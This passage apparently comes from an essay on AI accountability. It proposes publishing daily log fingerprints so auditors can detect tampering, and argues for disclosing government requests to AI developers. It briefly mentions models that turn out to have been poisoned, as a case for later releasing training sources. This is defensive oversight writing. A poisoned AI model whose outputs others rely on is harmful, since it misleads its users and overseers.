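The developer can avoid most of this by publishing only the latest fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an auditor can later use it to check whether anyone has rewritten the log. It can't show that an entry was true when written, so the auditor still needs access to the underlying data. If a model turns out to have been poisoned, the developer can release the relevant sources then.

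Officials could argue, as in Twitter's case, that publishing even the number of government requests would warn foreign targets. That is a reasonable objection to reporting a single request from an intelligence agency, and it might justify delaying the report or giving only a broad range. But it is a poor reason to hide a testing agency's request for better safeguards or a political official's request for friendlier answers about tariffs, because neither involves a foreign target who could be warned.
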